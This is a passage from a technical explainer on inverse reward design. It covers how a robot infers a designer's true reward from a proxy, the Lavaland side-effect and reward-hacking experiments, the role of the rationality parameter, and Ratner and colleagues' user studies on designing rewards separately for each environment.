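where $\hat P(\tilde w \mid w)$ is the fraction in Equation 4, without a prior. This is the slope of Ziebart and colleagues multiplied by the number of imaginary demonstrations.

The counts $\tilde\phi$ come from running the soft planner with Alice's proxy, so $\tilde\phi = \hat\phi(\tilde w)$ and the slope is zero at $w = \tilde w$. The function is concave, because it is a linear term minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is convex. The proxy's own weights are therefore a global maximum for any $\beta$.

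Other weights share the maximum if they differ from the proxy by a vector $u$ for which $u^\top\phi(\xi)$ is the same for all trajectories in training. Adding $u$ then changes every trajectory's reward by the same amount, so the soft planner behaves exactly as before and the likelihood doesn't change. On the two-route map, P therefore ties with Q and with every other candidate that gives the long route the same two-point advantage.

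MaxEnt-Z infers a reward close to the proxy wherever the proxy was tested in the training environment, and leaves the prior unchanged everywhere else. This is a reasonable way to interpret a reward function, but the exact model doesn't generally peak in the same place.

The peak depends on both the soft planner and the position of $\beta$. If we moved $\beta$ inside the integral and kept $\beta = 5$, the imagined demonstrator would follow their own reward five times as strictly as the planner follows the proxy. The true reward that best explains the planner's occasional trips across the grass would then have weights one fifth the size of the proxy's. With $\beta$ outside the integral, the demonstrator and the planner follow their rewards equally strictly, so the best-fitting weights equal the proxy's.

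With a hard planner, the likelihood no longer has a peak. Alice's proxy then produces the long route every time, which a soft demonstrator would do only with an infinitely strong preference for it. The MaxEnt-Z likelihood therefore keeps rising as the penalty on grass grows, and only the prior limits the inferred penalty.

### A designer who hates grass more than she wrote

We can illustrate the effect of the peak by adding a candidate T with weights (−1, −6, 0), which penalizes grass twice as much as P does. The planner is soft and $\beta = 5$. Alice can give her proxy the weights of P or those of S, and she chooses those of P.

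In the exact model, both P and T would almost certainly make this choice. For P, whose true reward is two points higher on the long route, the likelihood is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-5 \times 2 \times 0.762)} \approx 0.9995,$$

where 0.762 is the difference between the two proxies in how often they produce the long route (88% and 12% of the time). For T, the long route is eight points better and the likelihood is even closer to one. Alice's proxy therefore gives the robot no real evidence for P over T.

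MaxEnt-Z favours P over T by about 19 to one. Under T's weights, a soft demonstrator would cross the grass only once in about 3,000 trips, but the imaginary demonstrations cross it 12% of the time. The robot concludes that Alice must mind grass less than T implies. In the exact model, the planner causes the crossings, and Alice accepted them because her only other proxy was much worse.

The next table shows how likely several grass weights are relative to P's, with the dirt weight fixed at −1. In the last column, the exact model includes a third proxy with T's weights.

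| True grass weight | MaxEnt-Z | Exact, proxies P and S | Exact, proxies P, S and T |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (S) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| −2 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 1.43 |
| −3 (P) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −4 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| −6 (T) | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The disagreement about T depends on the proxy set. If Alice can also write T's weights, a designer who hates grass that much would usually write them, so the exact odds of P over T rise to 27 to one. MaxEnt-Z is then a better approximation for T than it first appeared. It in effect assumes that Alice could have expressed a stronger dislike of grass, which is probably true of someone who types in numbers.

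The exact likelihood with three proxies is highest at a grass weight of about −2.2, where it is 1.7 times as high as at P. With a soft planner, even a designer with P's weights does better by writing T's, because exaggerating the penalty makes the robot stick more closely to the long route. A designer who wrote only −3 therefore probably has a true grass weight closer to zero. The MaxEnt-Z likelihood can't reflect this, because it always peaks at the proxy.

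S is very unlikely in all three columns. The odds of P against S are the same in the first two, about 2,030 to one, because the two candidates have equal and opposite preferences between the routes. A test that asked the robot only whether Alice minds grass at all would show no difference between the methods.

MaxEnt-Z and the exact posterior can lead to different actions when the best choice depends on how strongly Alice dislikes the robot crossing grass. Suppose the deployed robot can avoid four squares of dirt by crossing one square of grass. Crossing gains one point if P is the true reward and loses two if T is. With equal priors for P, S and T, and Alice limited to the first two proxies, MaxEnt-Z gives P a probability of 95% and T 5%, so crossing gains 0.85 points on average. The exact posterior is split almost evenly between P and T, so crossing loses about half a point on average.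 A robot that maximizes expected reward would therefore cross the grass under MaxEnt-Z and go around it under the exact posterior.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared robots using each approximation with one that treats the proxy reward as the true reward. Their test environment, *Lavaland*, consists of grid maps made up of dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, so the ratio of dirt to grass is the same as in training. The maps are generated randomly by a process that favours neighbouring squares of the same terrain and penalises departures from these proportions, which keeps the amount of lava similar across test maps.

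The experiment has four conditions. In the first two, the robot has ready-made indicators for terrain:

- *Side effects.* There is one indicator for each terrain, including lava, which doesn't occur in training.
- *Reward hacking.* This condition uses the two sensors that always agree in training. In the test maps, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. A literal robot may head for the lava if it is closer than the real target.

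For both of these, the researchers drew the proxy uniformly at random from the possible reward functions.

In the other two conditions, the robot has no terrain indicators. It sees each square as a list of 50 numbers, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution whose centre and spread depend on the terrain. The designer wants to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and has forgotten that lava might exist. She can turn these values into a proxy in two ways:

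- *Raw observations.* The designer collects 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains and fits a linear function that predicts the reward from the 50 numbers.
- *Classifier features.* The designer trains a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and attaches the three values to the labels.

These conditions match the more realistic version of the lava story, in which the proxy gives lava an arbitrary reward.

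### Planning for the worst case

A robot that maximized expected reward would act as though the average weights were the true ones, so its uncertainty would have no effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample weights from the posterior and have the robot choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across those samples.

"Inverse Reward Design" describes two versions of this rule. One finds the single set of weights that gives the whole trajectory its lowest reward. The other, more cautious version finds the worst weights separately for each time step and adds up the resulting rewards.

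Suppose a route crosses one square of lava and one of ice, both unfamiliar terrains, and the robot has drawn two sets of weights from its posterior. The first gives lava −10 and ice +10, and the second gives lava +10 and ice −10. If the robot picks the worst set for the whole trajectory, the two squares total zero under either set, so the route seems harmless. If it picks the worst set at each step, it uses the first for the lava and the second for the ice, and the total is −20.

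In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the step-by-step version was substantially more robust. They suspect this is because the inference is approximate. The step-by-step version penalizes a dangerous terrain if even one sampled set of weights has a bad weight for it. The whole-trajectory rule needs a single sample with bad weights for every dangerous terrain, and there may be no such sample even when the posterior is correct. If four unfamiliar terrains are each good or bad with equal probability, ten random samples include at least one bad weight for each terrain 99.6% of the time, but they include a single sample in which all four are bad only 48% of the time.

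Worst-case planning also requires a reference point that has the same value under all the weights. One option the researchers tried was the logarithm of the integral in Equation 4, without the exponent $\beta$. Subtracting this from a trajectory's reward gives the log probability that a soft planner would take that trajectory. The average feature counts from training worked best as the reference, perhaps because the test maps resemble the training maps and the robot can usually find a familiar kind of route. The researchers expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

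They made these comparisons in the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions before running the full experiment, so they had already tuned the planner to two of the four conditions in which they tested it.

### Results

The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot's trajectory touched lava. They report that side effects and reward hacking were less common when the robot inferred the true reward than when it took the proxy literally. They also report that the inference reliably avoided these failures when the robot had terrain indicators. It helped the robot avoid lava without them too.

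Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the shares as bars in a chart and give no numbers in the text, so the size of the improvement is hard to state precisely. The chart's scale stops at 0.8 for the two conditions without indicators and at 0.4 for the two with them, so even the literal robot stayed out of the lava in more than half of the runs with indicators. Some of the random proxies presumably penalized lava by luck, and lava covers only a twentieth of each map. They discuss the results for Sample-Z and MaxEnt-Z together and don't say that either did better.

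Of the two conditions without indicators, raw observations gave much the same pattern as the simpler conditions, while classifier features were harder for all the robots, including the literal one. The literal robot does worse because the classifier has to label each lava square as dirt, grass or target. If it labels five lava squares at random, at least one becomes a target 87% of the time, and a robot that takes the proxy literally then has a strong incentive to go there.

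The inference suffers because the robot looks for a true reward that is linear in the 50 numbers, while the designer's proxy depends on the classifier's labels, which are not linear in those numbers. The robot therefore has to find a linear reward that explains the behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about it. With raw observations, the proxy is already linear, so finding such a reward is much easier.

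### Avoiding lava and having the right posterior

Whether a robot avoids lava is a poor measure of how accurately either method approximates the posterior. In the side-effects condition, if the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the other weights, Sample-Z, MaxEnt-Z and the exact model all leave its distribution unchanged from the prior. A robot that omitted the normalizing constant, or even ignored the proxy, would also leave it unchanged.

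The step-by-step planner makes the measure even less sensitive. The researchers chose it because it works even with poor posterior samples, which is sensible for a robot but hides errors in the approximation. The planner avoids lava if a few of the sampled weights treat it as bad, whether the posterior gives such weights a probability of 20% or 60%.

Conditions without indicators could show differences between the two methods more clearly. The 50 numbers vary from square to square even within one terrain, so changing the weights in nearly any direction has some effect on which training route is best. A reward that penalizes lava then no longer ties exactly with the proxy, and the approximation can affect how much probability that reward keeps. But the outcome measured was still the share of runs that touched lava, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't report their value of $\beta$, which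 determines how far MaxEnt-Z departs from the exact model.

The share of runs in which the robot touches lava also doesn't measure whether it did its job. A robot that never moved would get a perfect score, as long as it didn't start on lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with cautious planning. The robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, so it would pass by a giant pot of gold. They expect that robots will eventually have to ask the designer about such cases.

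The likelihood assumes that designers favour proxies that work well in training, but in the first two conditions a program drew the proxy weights uniformly at random. Those runs therefore show how the robot responds to a given proxy, but they don't test whether the likelihood describes how people choose one.

A direct test would use a map small enough to sum $\tilde Z$ exactly. It would simulate designers with known true rewards, then measure how much probability each approximation gives those rewards and how far its posterior is from the exact one. Hoegerman and Losey ran part of such a test for demonstrations and corrections when they measured the distance between the true weights and the robot's estimate. The Lavaland experiments include no comparable measurement for proxies, so they don't settle whether MaxEnt-Z or Sample-Z is more accurate. Later work by Ratner and colleagues and by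 Mindermann and colleagues kept proxies as the alternatives.

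## How the rationality parameter changes the width of the posterior

The rationality parameter $\beta$ expresses how well the robot thinks Alice chooses proxies. When $\beta$ is higher, the robot learns more from her choice, so its posterior is usually narrower. But raising $\beta$ narrows the posterior only for trade-offs that arose on the training map, and in the exact model it rarely narrows even those to a single value.

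### From a random designer to a perfect one

At $\beta = 0$, designers pick proxies at random whatever they want, so Alice's proxy is no evidence and the posterior equals the prior. On the two-route map, with a hard planner, one proxy per route and equal priors, the posterior changes with $\beta$ as follows:

| $\beta$ | P | Q | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.290 |
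| 1 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.00002 |

As $\beta$ grows without bound, the assumed designer approaches perfection, and the posterior rules out every reward under which another proxy would have done better. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) show in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that the posterior in this limit is the prior restricted to the rewards that the person's choice maximizes, with each reward's probability divided by the number of choices that tie for best.

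Jeon and colleagues write this limit as a list of inequalities, one for each alternative the person turned down. The two-route map has only one:

$$4w_{\text{dirt}} - 2w_{\text{grass}} \geq 0.$$

P and Q satisfy the inequality, and so does someone with a grass weight of −50. The inequality cuts the space of weights in half along a plane, ruling out the weights on one side and leaving the prior odds among the rest unchanged. More routes would add more planes, but the remaining weights would normally still form a region. This is why so many different weightings fitted the proxy in Jeon and colleagues' robot-arm example, which assumed a perfect designer.

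The posterior's limit for large $\beta$ depends on the normalizing constant. In Hoegerman and Losey's cup example, as $\beta$ grows, a robot that omits the constant becomes certain that the person wants the cup vertical, even when the person holds it horizontally.

With a soft planner, the limit can produce strange inferences. Suppose Alice can write the weights of S, P or T (the candidate with a grass weight of −6), which send the robot the long way 12%, 88% and nearly 100% of the time. T's weights are best for anyone who prefers the long route and S's for anyone who prefers the short one, so P's are never best for someone with a preference. If Alice writes P's weights anyway, a robot that assumes a perfect designer has to conclude that she is exactly indifferent between the routes. But she may have written down what she wants without exaggerating to correct for the planner's errors.

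Ghosal and colleagues also state that the robot becomes more confident as $\beta$ increases. Their proof compares only $\beta = 0$ with the limit of large $\beta$, and confidence can fall in between. Suppose there are three behaviours and two equally probable candidates. Under candidate A, Alice's behaviour is 0.1 points worse than the best and 10 points better than the worst. Under candidate B, it is 0.1 points better than both of the others. The probability of A rises from 50% at $\beta = 0$ to 57% at $\beta = 1$, because even a fairly careless designer would avoid the worst behaviour under A. It returns to 50% at a $\beta$ of about 3.5, then falls towards zero as the robot becomes confident in B.

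### Directions the training map didn't test

The lava weight keeps its prior distribution at any $\beta$, provided it is independent of the other weights under the prior. To see why, suppose we change a candidate's weights from $w$ to $w + u$, where $u^\top\phi_v$ is the same for every proxy $v$ in the proxy set. The change multiplies the numerator of the likelihood and every term of $\tilde Z$ by the same factor, which cancels, so $w$ and $w + u$ have the same likelihood at any $\beta$. We call such a $u$ an *untested direction*.

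Changing only the lava weight is an untested direction because no route crosses lava. Changing the reward for reaching the target is also untested on the two-route map, although the robot always reaches the target. Both routes earn that reward, so Alice's choice of proxy doesn't depend on it. Jeon and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that walks around a rug. When a person compares two trajectories that both end at the goal, the robot learns nothing about how much the goal is worth.

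Untested directions can also combine several weights. On the two-route map, the likelihood depends only on the long route's advantage over the short one, so that advantage is the only tested direction. In general, $k$ different behaviours can test at most $k-1$ directions, so the robots with 50 features in the harder Lavaland conditions would need at least 51 different behaviours to test every weight.

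The two sensors that always agree in training are a case in between. Suppose the prior for each sensor's grass weight is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two weights are independent. If the robot learned their sum exactly, the standard deviation of each weight would fall to 0.71. A larger $\beta$ can't reduce the remaining uncertainty, which is about how the sum divides between the sensors.

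So even a very large $\beta$ does not make the robot take the proxy literally. A robot that assumes a perfect designer is confident about the terrain that Alice tested, but it is still as uncertain about lava as it was before it saw the proxy.

A single number for the posterior's width may not show this difference. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer the reward behind language models that they had trained to write less toxic text. They measure the posterior's width by the log-determinant of its covariance, which in their approximation is the sum of the weights' log variances. For one model, this sum fell in each of five rounds of data. They correctly take a steady fall as evidence that fewer rewards fit the data, but the sum also falls if the posterior narrows a great deal for some weights and stays as wide as the prior for others.

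In a more telling check, the variance of the inferred reward for a piece of text was closely correlated ($r = 0.989$) with how far the text's features were from the training data. Some of this correlation is built in, since with a linear reward both quantities grow with the square of the features. Still, a robot needs its uncertainty to grow this way if it is to detect terrain, such as lava, that was missing from its training data.

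### How much the tested directions narrow

We can calculate how much Alice's proxy narrows the posterior along a tested direction. The usual measure is the *Fisher information*, which is how sharply the logarithm of the likelihood curves at a given candidate. If the posterior is roughly bell-shaped, its precision (one divided by its variance) is the prior's precision plus the Fisher information.

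We already have the slope of the log likelihood for the exact model, $\beta(\tilde\phi - \bar\phi(w))$, where $\bar\phi(w)$ is the average of the feature counts over the proxies that designers with true weights $w$ would write. To get the curvature, we differentiate again. The counts $\tilde\phi$ are fixed, and the average changes with $w$ at the rate

$$\nabla_w \bar\phi(w) = \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_w(\phi),$$

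where $\mathrm{Cov}_w(\phi)$ is the covariance of the feature counts over those same proxies. The information is therefore

$$I_{\text{exact}}(w) = \beta^2\,\mathrm{Cov}_w(\phi).$$

For MaxEnt-Z, the slope is $\beta(\tilde\phi - \hat\phi(w))$, and the average $\hat\phi(w)$ is over the trajectories of a soft planner with weights $w$. That planner doesn't involve $\beta$, so differentiating brings out no second factor:

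$$I_{\text{MaxEnt}}(w) = \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_w(\phi(\xi)).$$

Along an untested direction, every proxy gives the same total, so the covariance and the exact information are zero.

The two formulas differ by more than a factor of $\beta$, because in the exact model the covariance also depends on $\beta$. Better designers agree more about which proxy to write, so the feature counts vary less. Here is the information about the long route's advantage on the two-route map, with a hard planner and one proxy per route in the exact model:

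| $\beta$ | Exact, advantage of 2 (P) | Exact, advantage of 0.2 | MaxEnt-Z, advantage of 2 (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.248 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.0011 | 4.9 | 0.525 |

At P, the exact information peaks when $\beta$ is about 1.2 and is almost zero by $\beta = 5$. A near-perfect designer's choice shows which route is better, but not by how much. If $\beta = 1$, a designer with an advantage of 2 writes the long-route proxy 88% of the time and one with an advantage of 4 does so 98% of the time, so the choice is some evidence about the size of the advantage. If $\beta = 5$, both designers write it more than 99.99% of the time, so the robot can't tell them apart.

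The column for an advantage of 0.2 shows that even a good designer makes mistakes when two routes are almost equally good. The likelihood is therefore steep, and most informative, close to indifference and flat everywhere else. As $\beta$ increases, the likelihood approaches a step at zero advantage.

This is why the exact posterior can get narrower overall while the information at P disappears. Suppose the prior for the advantage is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3. After Alice writes the long-route proxy, the posterior standard deviation is 2.97 at $\beta = 0.1$, 2.17 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.83 at $\beta = 5$. It never gets below 1.81, the standard deviation of the half of the prior above zero.

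MaxEnt-Z has no such floor. With a soft planner, its likelihood peaks at the proxy's own weights, and each imaginary demonstration narrows it further. If Alice writes P's weights, the posterior standard deviation under the same prior is below 0.5 at $\beta = 50$ and keeps shrinking roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt\beta$. The demonstrations are informative about the size of the advantage because the imaginary demonstrator carelessly takes the short route 12% of the time. A robot that uses MaxEnt-Z with a large $\beta$ is therefore confident about how much Alice dislikes grass, although in the exact model a very competent designer's choice would leave this uncertain.

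In other settings too, people's decisions can be more informative when they are less clear-cut. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw, 2021) analyses people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. Their preferences are easier to identify when the decision problem is more uncertain. This uncertainty is about the world, not the person's competence, so the result is analogous to the one here but doesn't prove it.

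When a perfect designer picks one proxy from a set of ten, the robot learns only which is best, so there are ten possible answers. Mindermann and colleagues have the robot ask about pairs of proxies instead, so that it can eventually learn the whole ranking, which has 3,628,800 possibilities. The ranking includes comparisons between bad behaviours, which can show how strongly the designer dislikes each one. For example, a designer who would rather cross four squares of dirt than one square of grass must dislike grass at least four times as much as dirt.

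### The unit of reward

As Pitis noted about choices in general, only the product of $\beta$ and the rewards affects the likelihood. In the exact model, we therefore can't interpret a value of $\beta$ without knowing the prior. A robot with $\beta = 1$ and a prior standard deviation of 3 for each weight reaches the same conclusions as one with $\beta = 3$ and a standard deviation of 1, except that the weights it infers are three times as large.

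This makes published values hard to compare. Mindermann and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$ with weights between −9 and 9, which is equivalent to $\beta = 4.5$ with weights between −1 and 1. Ghosal and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector at one and use $\beta = 1$ by default. With 20 features, Mindermann and colleagues' vectors have a typical length of about 23, so their $\beta = 0.5$ corresponds to roughly 12 on vectors of length one. This comparison still ignores differences in the size of the features. Bou and colleagues fix both the corresponding parameter and the width of the prior, and their posterior narrows relative to the prior at a rate that depends on the product of the two.

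Even if many designers with Alice's wishes had chosen between the two proxies, the share who chose the long route would reveal only $\beta$ times the advantage. To separate $\beta$ from the advantage, the robot needs something with a known reward. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) first estimates the product of $\beta$ and a person's cost weights, then estimates $\beta$ separately and divides by it. An error in the estimate of $\beta$ distorts every difference in reward by the same proportion. If the estimate is 10% too high, every difference comes out about 9% too small, but the ranking of the options doesn't change.

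In MaxEnt-Z, doubling the weights and halving $\beta$ changes the likelihood. The imaginary demonstrator follows $w$ as strictly as the soft planner follows the proxy. This fixes the scale of the weights, so $\beta$ only sets the number of demonstrations. A value of $\beta$ that works well with MaxEnt-Z is therefore a poor guide to the right value for Sample-Z.

### The cost of getting it wrong

Mindermann and colleagues warn that $\beta$ may need tuning for each application. They write that setting it too low is inefficient and setting it too high can lead to overfitting.

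In the two-route map, suppose Alice's true reward is equally likely to be P or S, and her actual $\beta$ is 1, so she writes the worse proxy 12% of the time. We score the robot by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to her true reward, averaged over many such cases, so a lower score is better. A robot that assumes the correct $\beta$ scores 0.37, and one that ignores her proxy scores 0.69. If the robot's $\beta$ is five times too low, it scores 0.56. If it is five times too high, it scores 1.19, much worse than if it had ignored the proxy. That robot assumes Alice writes the worse proxy only once in 22,000 choices, so when she does write it, the robot gives almost no probability to her true reward.

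Ghosal and colleagues give a general argument for the same asymmetry. They prove that if a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward is at most $\exp(-\beta g)$, where $g$ is the reward the person gave up. Overestimating $\beta$ therefore makes the robot exponentially more confident in a wrong reward function.

They also claim, incorrectly, that if the person chose optimally, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever $\beta$ the robot assumes, which would make underestimating $\beta$ safe. The proof maximizes only the numerator of the likelihood and leaves out the normalizing constant. If P is Alice's true reward and she correctly writes the long-route proxy, T has a higher likelihood than P at every finite $\beta$ above zero, because T's advantage of 8 makes that proxy even more probable. A weaker statement is true and supports much the same advice.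 When the person chooses optimally from $n$ options, the likelihood of the true reward is at least $1/n$ for any $\beta$, where $1/n$ is the probability of making that choice by picking at random.

Their experiments support the asymmetry more directly. Simulated people gave demonstrations, compared pairs of trajectories or stopped a robot partway, on ten-by-ten grids with squares of four colours. The robot considered 1,000 possible rewards and received five pieces of feedback. When the simulated people were much less competent than the default of $\beta = 1$ implies, a robot that used the default did significantly worse than one that knew the correct value. When they were more competent than the default implies, using it made little difference.

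That result comes from measuring the reward lost by a robot that plans with the average of its posterior. When Ghosal and colleagues instead measured the error in the weights, underestimating $\beta$ did increase it. If the posterior is too wide, its average often points in about the right direction but is too close to zero, and a robot that plans with that average can still choose the right route.

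The width matters more in inverse reward design than it did in those experiments, because the Lavaland robots plan for the worst case among sampled rewards. A robot that underestimates $\beta$ may therefore avoid grass and dirt nearly as much as lava. Overestimating $\beta$ does limited harm here too. It can make the robot badly wrong about how Alice feels about grass, but it leaves the lava weight at its prior, so the original accident doesn't recur.

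*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a stronger result in favour of low values. It used gridworld demonstrations from four kinds of expert, ranging from random to optimal, and trained the learner on each kind with each of four values of $\beta$. With little data, the learner did best when $\beta$ was set below the expert's true rationality. If the inference were exact and the prior correct, the true $\beta$ would give the best score on average, so the advantage probably comes from the method's approximations or its prior. The result is still relevant to inverse reward design, which also relies on approximations and often has only one proxy to learn from.

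### Setting and fitting the value

Researchers most often choose $\beta$ by hand. Ghosal and colleagues note that earlier work either leaves it out, which is equivalent to setting it to one, or uses one value for every kind of feedback. The experiments in *MAVRL* (2026) simulate preferences with $\beta = 5$. *MAVRL* sets the scale of another parameter, its sensitivity to regret, from the data by dividing a constant by a typical regret, usually the median. The same approach would suit proxy rewards because it removes the dependence on the unit of reward. On the two-route map, where the proxies differ by two points under each candidate, a constant of 1 would give $\beta = 0.5$.

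Another approach is to set $\beta$ from the size of the designer's errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a baseline that assigns each demonstrator a fixed $\beta$ based on a declared level of suboptimality, before it fits any reward. This uses the link between average error and $\beta$ that Jeon and colleagues derived, but the link varies with the true reward, and a robot that fixes one value in advance has to ignore that variation.

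Ghosal and colleagues instead fit $\beta$ to people's behaviour. They give a person a known reward, ask for feedback that serves it, and find the $\beta$ that makes the feedback most probable. On the two-route map, if 18 of 20 designers with P's reward wrote the better proxy, the estimate would be $\tfrac12\ln(18/2) \approx 1.1$. In simulations with four known rewards and five pieces of feedback for each, the estimates were off by about 0.05 on average. A robot using these estimates learned new rewards about as well as one given the true $\beta$.

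Fitting $\beta$ also helped when the simulated people didn't follow the exponential rule. In one test, they were short-sighted and paid too much attention to the most intense moments. Regret was scaled so that 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is as bad as acting at random. It was 0.37 for the robot with the default $\beta$, 0.11 for the robot with a fitted $\beta$, and 0.05 for a robot that knew the exact biases. Fitting made little difference for people who were too optimistic about chance events, and there are systematic errors that no $\beta$ can correct.

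They then ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately hard to use. For each reward, the researchers fitted $\beta$ to the person's feedback on the other four rewards. The fitted value improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for, because a robot that overestimates how reliable people's demonstrations are keeps asking for them.

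The participants in these experiments didn't write reward functions, so the results don't show what $\beta$ is for designers. Measuring it the same way would be awkward because an engineer who receives the true weights can copy them into the proxy. The oversights that inverse reward design is meant to correct then wouldn't appear in the experiment. The experimenter would have to convey the goal another way, such as through a description or examples of good and bad behaviour.

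Even a good calibration can overestimate $\beta$ if it uses few choices. On the two-route map, a designer with $\beta = 1$ has an 8% chance of getting 20 out of 20 choices right, and the best-fitting $\beta$ is then infinite.

A single value of $\beta$ may also not be enough. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes a different, known $\beta$ for each teacher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, language models learn from people's comparisons of their outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives each of these comparisons its own $\beta$, with lower values where the answer is expected to be less reliable.

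*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a separate $\beta$ for each feature in each question. Setting one of these values to zero removes the feature from the likelihood, on the assumption that the person wasn't paying attention to it. This would help when a designer overlooked something that did occur in training. If the robot assumed Alice had ignored grass, it would score both routes by their dirt alone. Her proxy would then have the same probability, 0.018, under P, Q and S, so the posterior would equal the prior. A single $\beta$ for all features can't express this, because lowering it also makes the robot trust Alice less about dirt.

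A robot can also treat $\beta$ as unknown and average the likelihood over several values. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves inferring $\beta$ along with the reward to future work, but the calculation is short for a single proxy on the two-route map. If $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 5, the average likelihood of Alice's proxy is 0.810 under P and 0.190 under S, so the odds of P over S are about 4.3. The odds would be 22,000 with $\beta = 5$ alone.

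## Combining several environments or several designed rewards

The robot cannot tell P from Q using Alice's proxy for the two-route map, however competent it assumes her to be, because neither route crosses lava. A second proxy, written for a map with lava, can help the robot distinguish them. Ratner and colleagues turned this idea into a method called *independent reward design*. The designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the robot treats all of them as evidence about one true reward.

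### One proxy per environment

Ratner and colleagues assume that the designer writes each proxy on the basis of the true reward and that one environment, ignoring the other environments and proxies. Given the true reward, the proxies are then independent, so their likelihoods multiply:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi_1)}{\tilde Z_1(w)} \times \cdots \times \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi_N)}{\tilde Z_N(w)} \times P(w).$$

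Here $\tilde\phi_i$ stands for the feature counts that proxy $i$ produces in environment $i$. Each environment has its own normalizing constant, which the robot estimates from sampled proxies.

Suppose Alice also writes a proxy for a second map, where the long route again crosses six squares of dirt and the short one crosses two of dirt and one of lava. Her proxy sends the robot the long way. With a hard planner, one proxy per route and $\beta = 1$, the two likelihoods combine as follows:

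| Candidate | Weights (dirt, grass, lava) | Likelihood, grass map | Likelihood, lava map | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (−1, −3, 0) | 0.881 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Q | (−1, −3, −10) | 0.881 | 0.998 | 0.879 | 0.980 |
| S | (−1, −1, 0) | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The grass map counts against S, the lava map counts against both P and S, and only Q does well on both.

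The two proxies can have very different weights because each map has a terrain that the other lacks. Alice might write (−1, −3, 0) for the first map and (−1, 0, −10) for the second. If the robot averaged them, it would get a grass weight of −1.5 and cross the grass on the first map, which Alice did not want and her proxy for that map would have prevented. The inference avoids this because it uses only the behaviour that each proxy produces on its own map.

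When several environments are combined, a direction in weight space stays untested only if none of them tests it. A map with two routes tests a single direction, so 50 suitably different maps could test all 50 features of the harder Lavaland conditions.

### Two user studies

Ratner and colleagues developed the method mainly to make reward design easier. An engineer who tunes one reward for many environments often fixes the robot's behaviour in one and breaks it in another. They compared their method with this approach in studies on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where every participant tried both.

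In the first study, 30 people used sliders to set the reward weights for a robot on a grid with several kinds of terrain. They worked on five environments, either one at a time or all together. They saw the path that a hidden true reward produced and adjusted the sliders until the robot followed it. Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could measure regret, which they did on 100 new, randomly generated environments. A robot with separately designed rewards planned with the mean of its posterior, while a robot with a joint reward planned with that reward as given.

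Separate design took less time than joint design ($p = 0.04$) and led to lower regret ($p < 0.01$). Participants also found it easier, with an average rating of 5.49 against 2.35. Everyone did the separate task first, so any practice effect would have favoured joint design.

The second study had 60 participants and a simulated robot arm that moved near a person, a vase and a table. The four weights applied to the arm's distance from the table, the vase, and the person's head and torso. This time the researchers varied the order of the tasks because a pilot had shown strong learning effects. The results were similar. Across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret.

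In separate design, unlike the usual practice, the designer works on one environment at a time and the robot treats the rewards as evidence. To tell the two effects apart, Ratner and colleagues applied the same kind of inference to the joint rewards. This reduced the regret from joint design in the grid study, but separate design still did significantly better in both studies. Some of the remaining gap may come from their likelihood for joint rewards, which is open to the objection discussed below.

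### When the advantage disappeared

Three further grid studies varied the environments. One varied how many rewards produce the desired path in each environment and how many produce it in all of them. Separate design was still faster overall and led to lower regret. But when few rewards produced the desired path in an environment, regret was no longer significantly lower. Designing for even one such environment is hard, so dividing the work helps less.

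These difficult environments nevertheless led to lower regret under both methods. That agrees with the earlier calculation on the two-route map, where a long-route proxy was much stronger evidence when only one in ten proxies produced the long route.

Another study varied how many of the five terrains appeared in each environment. Separate design had its advantage over joint design when three or four appeared. With only two, the trade-off is easy under either method. With all five, the designer has to set every weight in every environment, as in joint design, and the two methods performed about the same.

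The last study varied the number of environments. Separate design still produced lower regret and was easier to use, but it was significantly faster only with five environments, not with three, seven or nine. Averaged over the sensitivity studies, it reduced time by 25.7% and regret by 43.6%, much smaller reductions than in the two main studies.

All the participants copied a path they were shown. Real designers have to decide what good behaviour is in each environment, and they may decide inconsistently. Ratner and colleagues leave testing for this inconsistency to future work.

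### One reward written for many environments

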